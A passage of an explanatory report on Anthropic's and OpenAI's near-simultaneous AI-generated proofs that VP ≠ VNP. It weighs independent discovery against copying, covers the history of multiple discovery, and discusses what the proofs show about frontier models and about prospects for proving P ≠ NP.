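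Claude's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, according to 凤凰网, which doesn't give the title. What the citation means depends on which manuscript it is. If it is the one on the cubic bound, Claude may have mentioned it only as the previous record. If it is the matrix multiplication paper, and the proof uses something from it, then Anthropic's theorem depends partly on OpenAI's public work. Either way, the citation shows that Claude, or someone at Anthropic, knew of at least one of OpenAI's manuscripts. The published accounts of OpenAI's paper don't mention its references, so they don't show whether it cites anything by Anthropic.

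The connection with ETH is more speculative. Ryan Williams showed around 2010 that one can turn faster algorithms for satisfiability into lower bounds. Suppose that very hard problems had small circuits. A computer could guess such a circuit and use the fast algorithm to check it, and would then solve the problems in less time than diagonalization proves they need. This contradiction shows that the small circuits do not exist. An algorithm that barely beats brute force is enough for arguments of this kind, and the refutation of ETH supplied one. Computational Complexity mentions a consequence noticed by Bernardo Subercaseaux: an ordinary computer can imitate T steps of a computer that guesses in time

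$$2^{\,O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)},$$

which is less than the obvious $2^{O(T)}$.

Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson says that the VP ≠ VNP proofs use anything from the ETH papers, though the dates allow it, since by 6 November each company had had eleven days to read the other's refutation. The compression and diagonalization in the proofs sound like Williams's general plan, and OpenAI's follow-up papers also connect fast 3-SAT algorithms with lower bounds, but Williams's method is for logic circuits.

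If the October publications were decisive, models without access to them should do much worse. Either company could test this by giving its model the problem again with only the literature up to September. If the model still arrived at spectral prices and graph polynomials, the older literature would have been enough. That would be evidence against the idea that OpenAI's manuscripts led both models to the same method, though not against Strassen's influence.

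Two proofs can be discovered independently even if they draw on the same sources, just as two students who learned a method from the same textbook can each solve an exercise alone. Joint credit requires only that neither side saw the other's proof. Treating the proofs as two separate signs of how hard the conjecture was requires more than that, because a common source may have made it easier for both sides to prove. When miho calls the VP ≠ VNP proofs independently developed, this can mean at most that they were discovered independently, because their sources overlap.

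Two results with a common source can appear within hours of each other, as happened in cryptography. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two papers that reached a preprint server 3 hours 18 minutes apart. Both were on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop a recipient from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the same open question that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for two hours at a time and redirected it between runs. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used the same model through a UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions.

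Neither team had seen the other's paper. A friend of Ragavan's, who was also Ananth's student, noticed the overlap before either paper was public. The gap between the two papers was even shorter than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can be explained without a leak or a reaction to a competitor. Both teams started at about the same time because of the talk, and they probably worked at a similar pace because they used the same model. Ragavan said the whole thing took two weeks and a day. If two papers are posted at random times in a 15-day window, the chance that they appear within 3 hours 18 minutes of each other is about 1.8%. The common source therefore explains why the papers appeared within weeks of each other rather than years, but it was luck that they appeared within hours.

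The model's first construction was also essentially one that Anne Broadbent and her collaborators had published earlier that year. Ananth recognised it only just before posting. A model can take a central idea from the literature without its users noticing, so it is hard to judge from a bibliography alone what either VP ≠ VNP proof takes from earlier work.

The parallel is imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, and no one has identified a counterpart to the Berkeley talk that led both companies to work on Valiant's conjecture. The refutation of ETH may have been that event, since it simultaneously showed both companies that major conjectures in complexity theory were within reach.

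### Multiple discovery in science

Long before AI, scientists often made the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, logarithms and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist. After people had boats and steam engines, for example, someone was bound to build a steamboat.

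In 1961 Robert Merton, also a sociologist, went further and concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many apparent exceptions were cases in which other researchers were close to the same result and gave up when they saw it in print. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

The psychologist Dean Simonton pointed out in the 1970s that these numbers roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many opportunities for it. If possible discoveries average one successful discoverer each, 37% will have none, 37% will have exactly one and 26% will have two or more. With 179 pairs, the same distribution predicts about 60 triples and 15 groups of four, close to what Merton and Barber found. It fits the few larger groups less well.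 On this view, multiples show only that enough people were trying, not that a discovery was inevitable.

Both views give reason to expect a second proof of VP ≠ VNP, because the ingredients were public and two companies with large computing budgets were working on famous open problems. But the research gives no reason to expect the proofs to appear less than four hours apart. Only about a fifth of the multiple discoveries that Merton and Barber studied were made within a year of each other, and about a third were ten or more years apart.

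Merton's point about researchers who give up may explain part of the difference. A mathematician who saw a rival's proof in a journal often had only a half-finished draft, and completing it took months and earned little credit. An AI company can finish a proof with little effort or may already have one, and it can publish on GitHub in minutes. Pairs of discoveries that once went unrecorded because the second discoverer stopped now appear as two releases on the same day.

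Ogburn and Thomas's list contains an even closer match in timing. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone in Washington, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of a similar invention at the same office. Ten years later, the patent examiner swore that he had shown Gray's confidential filing to Bell. Bell denied it, and the examiner had previously sworn the opposite. Historians still disagree about what happened. Even when two people have worked on the same invention for years, one can still look at the other's papers at the end, so the frequency of multiple discovery does not rule out copying in a particular case.

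### A leak or copying

The best argument for copying is that the two proofs, posted four hours apart, use the same unusual combination of tools.

However, OpenAI could not easily have copied a published proof in the time available. Its model would have had to write 440,000 lines of Lean in 3 hours 47 minutes, or about 1,900 lines a minute. Many copies of a model can together write that fast, but each line also has to pass Lean's checks and fit with the rest. In the Riemann project, Claude and Alpöge produced 17 million lines in 41 days, or about 17,000 an hour. At that pace, 440,000 lines would take about 25 hours. The comparison is rough, because the 41 days included finding the proof, and OpenAI may have used more computers or reused old code. If Anthropic's files were already visible on a separate branch before the merge, OpenAI would have had longer, but even six hours would be far too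 short at this pace.

By comparison, the human experts O'Donnell and Kintali took up to two days to post their own versions of the ETH refutation, which they were trying to simplify.

The length of OpenAI's code is also odd for a copy. Anthropic's 73,000 lines were public, and the quickest way to steal the result would have been to rename and rearrange parts of them. A company in a hurry would be unlikely to make the code six times as long. It would also have kept the better bound, but OpenAI's exponent of 5/4 is worse than the 4/3 in Anthropic's paper. 张 reports differences at key steps, and the stronger theorems that OpenAI published the next day also suggest that it did not copy the proof.

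A leak before the release would have allowed more time than the few hours between the two posts. If OpenAI had its result on 6 November, a leak from Anthropic to OpenAI must have happened before then. A leak in the other direction could have happened at any time up to 23 November, and 17 days would have been ample time to produce Anthropic's shorter Lean proof. Claude's stronger bound is evidence against simple copying, since a copied proof would have given 5/4, but a model given the main idea could have improved the bound.

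A company is more likely to leak a rumour than a proof. Aaronson had heard from several sources that the labs held unpublished results in cryptography, but he doubted the details because statements get distorted as people pass them on. Even a vague rumour can be useful, because a company chooses among hundreds of open problems, and news that a competitor has solved one is a good reason to spend more computing time on it. Such a tip would help explain why both companies proved the same theorem in the same month, but not the spectral prices and graph polynomials, unless whoever passed it on understood the proof and mentioned the method.

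Aaronson, Fortnow, 张, 凤凰网 and miho report no contact between the companies about the proof, and none of them accuses either company of copying. The lack of such reports is some evidence against copying from the published files, because both repositories are open to inspection. A copy tends to preserve things the original did not need, such as an odd definition or an unused lemma, and anyone can search the two Lean proofs for them. It is much weaker evidence against a private conversation, which leaves nothing in the code. The most useful record for checking that possibility would be the date each company first set its model to work on Valiant's conjecture and what the people involved had told it to try.

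## What the two proofs say about frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same famous conjecture with different models, and people disagree about what this shows about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Some think research-level mathematics is now a general ability of these models, not limited to one company's. More sceptical readers think VP ≠ VNP was by then ready to be solved, so the proofs are better evidence about the problem than about the models. Others see a sign that the two companies are close in ability, though one shared success is weak evidence of this.

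These readings overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If the models' ability is general, they should also solve conjectures on which nobody has made recent progress. If they succeeded because the right tools already existed, they should do much worse on problems that lack such tools.

### Research mathematics as a general ability

张 reports that Ben Livshits, a researcher at Imperial College London, told New Scientist that AI can now do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) goes further and writes of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians". Two days earlier, Aaronson had predicted that AI would open up "a whole new continent of mathematical truth" instead of settling a question here and there.

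OpenAI's October release provides the best measurement, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9.3%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. The 372 include 90 problems from a list of 500 that AI models had picked as the most important in mathematics, so the solved problems were not all obscure.

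In June, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there were hundreds of failures for each AI proof. By October, OpenAI's model had about ten failures for each success. The comparison is loose because Fortnow was not counting a particular set of problems, but the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

OpenAI's papers of 24 November add two results that surprised experts. One is a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. If so, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8. The factor is 8 for the method taught in school, 7 for Strassen's method from the 1960s, and about 5.2 for the exponent of 2.37117 that Google DeepMind reached in August. Many theorists had hoped to get the factor down to 4. Gasarch wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he had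 expected either a further improvement or a long pause, and that a proof that 2.25 was optimal had never occurred to him.

The other result is about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N numbers into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about N log N steps. In October OpenAI replaced log N with about $(\log N)^{0.9999999999999}$, which saves less than one part in a trillion for a million numbers. Seven weeks later it proved that the power can be lowered to 1/2, and essentially no further, for circuits whose gates only scale and add numbers. For a million numbers, that reduces the log factor from about 20 to about 4.5, leaving out constants. The lower bounds shocked Aaronson most in both cases.

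The matrix multiplication result uses tools related to those in the VP ≠ VNP proof, so the 24 November papers are not independent of that proof. Settling several neighbouring questions with one new method is weaker evidence of general ability than settling as many unrelated ones.

An algorithm for minimum spanning trees is better evidence in this respect. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, where the weight of a link might be the length of cable between two towns. Computer scientists already had a randomized algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor α(n), which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Removing this factor was nevertheless a major open problem for decades, and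 Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes it. They worked outside the AI companies and used GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can buy access to. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they write that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked and simplified the argument. The problem has little to do with Strassen's spectrum or with polynomials, so a single trick from algebraic complexity cannot explain both this result and VP ≠ VNP.

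Anthropic's progress also suggests that the ability is not specific to OpenAI. In spring 2026, Mowshowitz called mathematics "a relative weak point for Anthropic" in *AI #162* and quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that Claude, unlike OpenAI's and Google's models, was not solving open problems. Less than eight months later, Claude had proved VP ≠ VNP and, with Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis. However, only OpenAI has published a success rate, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Claude solves 1% or 20% of the open problems it tries.

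The ability is general within mathematics and theoretical computer science, but it does not extend to every kind of skilled work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In mathematics, Lean can reject a wrong answer before anyone sees it, but most office work has no similar check. Research also includes understanding results and finding uses for them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that new uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372.

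### Was the problem ripe?

The argument for ripeness follows from Ogburn and Thomas's view that a discovery becomes likely once its ingredients exist. Aaronson, Fortnow and Gasarch do not make this argument in their posts, but several facts support it. Strassen's spectrum was available, and OpenAI's October papers had drawn attention to matrix multiplication. Experts also expected the algebraic problem to be the easier one. According to Computational Complexity, Valiant suggested that an algebraic approach might make it easier to tell the permanent from the determinant, and Aaronson writes that people had seen the conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians have far more tools when variables can take many values instead of just 0 and 1.

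The experts' reactions count against the idea that the problem was ripe, which usually means that specialists can see how a proof might go. Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, although 张 reports that he also told New Scientist it provides powerful tools for studying how hard computational problems are. In August, the best circuit bound for the permanent was still only n² log log n.

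Specialists also had time to study the most relevant October result. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the new matrix multiplication method and gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October, three weeks after the result's release. Other work extended the method to all fields. Nobody outside the companies announced a matching lower bound or a proof of Valiant's conjecture before 23 November. This is only weak evidence, because mathematicians often need months or years to turn a new idea into a theorem, and a model can try hundreds of variations in that time.

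A better argument against ripeness is that models have solved problems that seemed stuck. For its August release, OpenAI chose ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). If recent human progress were necessary, these should have been among the last that models solved. Work on VP ≠ VNP, however, had advanced more recently, when researchers proved superpolynomial bounds for constant-depth circuits in 2021.

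The field may have lacked only someone who knew all the relevant literature and could try a very large number of combinations. If so, a problem can be ripe for a model without any specialist expecting it to be solved. The ripeness reading is then hard to distinguish from the first reading, because "ripe" would just mean that current models can solve the problem.

OpenAI could test the two explanations by giving the model it used in August all the papers public by early November, but none of OpenAI's unpublished work, and asking it to prove VP ≠ VNP with the same amount of computation that the later model used. If the August model succeeded, the new literature had made the difference. If it failed repeatedly while the later model succeeded again, the improvement in the model would be the better explanation. Each model would need more than one run, since either could succeed or fail by chance.

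### How close the two companies are

People usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. On 11 November, Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled a little more than four months of normal progress. Within about a week, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Fable 5.2, and Hong describes the two as the models at the top of the index.

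Small differences on the index mean little. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the same model 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch had presumably recalculated its scores. At 14 points a year, two points equal about seven weeks of progress. At that rate, a lead of 17 days, the time between OpenAI's stated discovery and its release, equals about 0.7 points, and a lead of 3 hours 47 minutes equals 0.006.

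A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's six-point difference between subjects was larger than the two-point gap between the models' overall scores. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology but not mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering, and Fable 5.2 was capable but expensive.

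In the spring, Mowshowitz thought that the persistent parity between the leading companies' models "requires explanation". The near tie on VP ≠ VNP fits that trend but adds little evidence for it, since people noticed this theorem because both companies had proved it.

Suppose both companies try the same 100 famous conjectures, and one solves 30 while the other solves 10. If their successes are unrelated, both will solve about three of the same conjectures. The companies look equally successful on those three, although one solved three times as many conjectures overall. A fair comparison also needs the conjectures that only one company solved, about 27 for the stronger company and seven for the weaker one.

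The overlap would also help test the ripeness reading. If the stronger company solved 30 of the 100 problems and the weaker one solved ten, they would share about three by chance. If they shared all ten, success would clearly depend heavily on the problem. The next step would be to check whether the shared problems had seen recent progress in the literature or were simply easier.

The theorems do not give a clear ranking either, because Anthropic had the better bound on 23 November and OpenAI had a much better one the next day. The companies would be easier to compare if an independent group gave them the same unpublished problems, deadline and computing budget.

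### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can see the finished proofs, but to judge how able the models are, they would also need to know how often the models failed, how much computation they used and how much people helped. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed some of this for earlier results, but not for VP ≠ VNP.

| Result | Model | Cost | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Under $2,000 each | Not disclosed |
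| Navier–Stokes, September | Internal OpenAI model | Millions of dollars, about 10,000 agents | Several Millennium problems |
| 372 problems, October | Internal OpenAI model | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, on average | About 4,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | Internal models at both companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A model that proved one famous conjecture has a success rate of about 10% if the company tried ten, and 0.1% if it tried a thousand. The public sees the same paper and Lean code in both cases. Willison made this point in August, when OpenAI gave the cost of its ten successes but not the number of problems on which it had spent $2,000 and found nothing.

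Even a published rate depends on the choice of problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a test of how useful AI is for research-level mathematics. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement and 9.3% from the October release. The rates differ because the problems were different, not because models got worse between June and October. A rate for one set of problems therefore can't be used to predict how a model would do on conjectures as hard as VP ≠ VNP.

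Failed attempts also raise the cost of each solved problem. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem it solved, and between $400,000 and $4 million in total. The Navier–Stokes proof alone cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A proof of VP ≠ VNP could have cost as little as a typical October result or thousands of times more, and any estimate of how soon others could do the same depends heavily on which is true.

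Computation matters so much because Lean makes it easy to pick out a correct proof. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem in a single run. A person who runs it once will almost certainly fail. A company that starts 10,000 independent runs will fail with probability

$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.00005,$$

so it is almost certain to find a proof, and Lean will identify it among thousands of wrong ones. Real runs of the same model are not fully independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes, but many attempts still help a great deal.

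Human guidance is harder to quantify. According to Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, as summarised in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt. A success after months of expert advice is evidence about a team, so it is weaker evidence about the model alone than a success from a single prompt. Anthropic says that Claude found the VP ≠ VNP proof, but that leaves open who chose the problem, how many approaches people had suggested, and whether anyone stopped unpromising runs. The choice of problem can matter a lot. Axios reports that OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems.

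When companies withhold such details, people fill the gaps with rumours. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, many speculated that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic instead announced on the Monday an attack that works on an encryption method that is not widely used and would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms.

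### Unreleased models and products on sale

Neither company used a model that the public can buy, so the ECI scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not apply to the models that proved VP ≠ VNP. The gap between internal and public models can be large. Axios reports that in September OpenAI called the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

A company can also use its models differently from how its customers do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for a customer's hardest projects and emphasises professional documents, coding and computer use. Customers have usage limits and pay for each attempt. They rarely run 10,000 agents on one question, and most of their questions have no Lean proof to show whether an answer is right.

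The abilities of internal models sometimes reach customers quickly. OpenAI credited its August results to an early version of Astra, which it described as its next major model, and by October Epoch was comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. But customers can't tell from this when they will get the OpenAI model that proved VP ≠ VNP, or whether OpenAI will change it before it goes on sale.

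Results obtained with the products, such as the minimum spanning tree algorithm, are therefore better evidence of what the products can do. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These cases show that public models can produce new research, but this evidence has the same weakness as the companies' announcements, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

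Price alone would not stop outsiders from trying. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so the 14 million tokens that Anthropic's model needed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis would cost $560, not counting input. A researcher with a modest grant could pay for hundreds of such runs.

VP ≠ VNP is a convenient test of released models because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out before 23 November and cannot have learned the proofs in training. Researchers could turn off web access, ask each model many times to prove the theorem in Lean, and count the successes. Even a few successes would show that customers already have access to the ability behind the November proofs. If several hundred runs produced none, the internal models or the companies' methods of using them would have to be considerably better than what customers get.

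### How far away a proof of P ≠ NP is

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree most about what comes next. In June Fortnow predicted on Computational Complexity that nobody would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, whether "man or machine, separately or working together". Polynomial-time algorithms can work in ways that have no visible connection with the problem they solve. Fortnow's example was an absurd method for finding a clique, a group of points in a network all linked to one another. It computes numbers called eigenvalues from the network and checks whether two of them in prime-numbered positions differ by more than a given amount. The method does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with every other fast method.

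One reader objected that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms, since it shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Another reader replied that ruling out all algorithms is easier than ruling out only the fast ones. The November proofs rule out every small arithmetic circuit, whatever its design, so this kind of result is possible in at least one setting. The result does not extend to ordinary computers, which can manipulate individual bits.

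Fortnow's argument in November centred on this difference. He wrote on Computational Complexity that the theorem does not provide a technique for "the full power of computation", and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". He added "for now", which is more cautious than his earlier forecast for a lifetime, though he didn't withdraw that forecast. Kanade's view that P versus NP needs new methods supports Fortnow's conclusion.

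One of Fortnow's practical objections is weaker now than it was in June. At that time he could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of the elementary fact that P is closed under complement, which means that if a computer can quickly answer a yes-or-no question, it can also quickly give the opposite answer. By November, both companies' models had written tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean about complexity classes. His mathematical objection doesn't depend on how well models write Lean.

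Aaronson told a colleague that he had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. In odds, he went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1. The last change implies that he considered the new theorem only about 1.26 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. The theorem could hardly have moved him much, because most experts already believed that VP ≠ VNP.

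These percentages are about whether P ≠ NP is true, not when someone will prove it. On 24 November Aaronson declined to guess whether a proof would come the next day or in a year. He had good reason to be careful. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone asked him at a dinner on 19 November whether AI would still need several years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

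On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". The matrix multiplication and Fourier results had come out the evening before. He had never expected proving that the matrix multiplication exponent is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, so OpenAI's result made him think a proof of P ≠ NP must be closer.

That inference depends on his having ranked the two problems correctly. He may have overestimated how hard the matrix problem was, in which case its solution is little evidence about P ≠ NP. The matrix bound also concerns arithmetic circuits, where the new methods work. Fortnow objected that there is no technique for general computation, and neither the matrix bound nor the Fourier result provides one.

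The main question is therefore whether models can prove strong lower bounds for Boolean circuits or ordinary algorithms. In a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow named two targets he thought "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP, though he expected attempts at both to fail. The first is to show that every problem with a fast randomized algorithm also has a deterministic algorithm that runs in less than exponential time, and the second is to show that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time. A reader also suggested proving a superpolynomial lower bound for an NP problem on Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth.

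A proof of any of these would be good evidence for Aaronson's view, especially if its method did not depend on polynomials. OpenAI's October proof that L = BPL is a step towards the first, because it shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. If models keep solving algebraic problems for several years but prove none of these, Fortnow's view will look better. Aaronson's forecast is harder to test, because he has not said how soon "not far" is.

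Gasarch proposed another test on the blog Computational Complexity. No one has proved the new matrix multiplication bound for Boolean circuits, and he wrote that "the good money" is on it being true there but staying unproved for a long time. His own forecast, at least half in jest, was to wait 35 days, until 3 January 2027.
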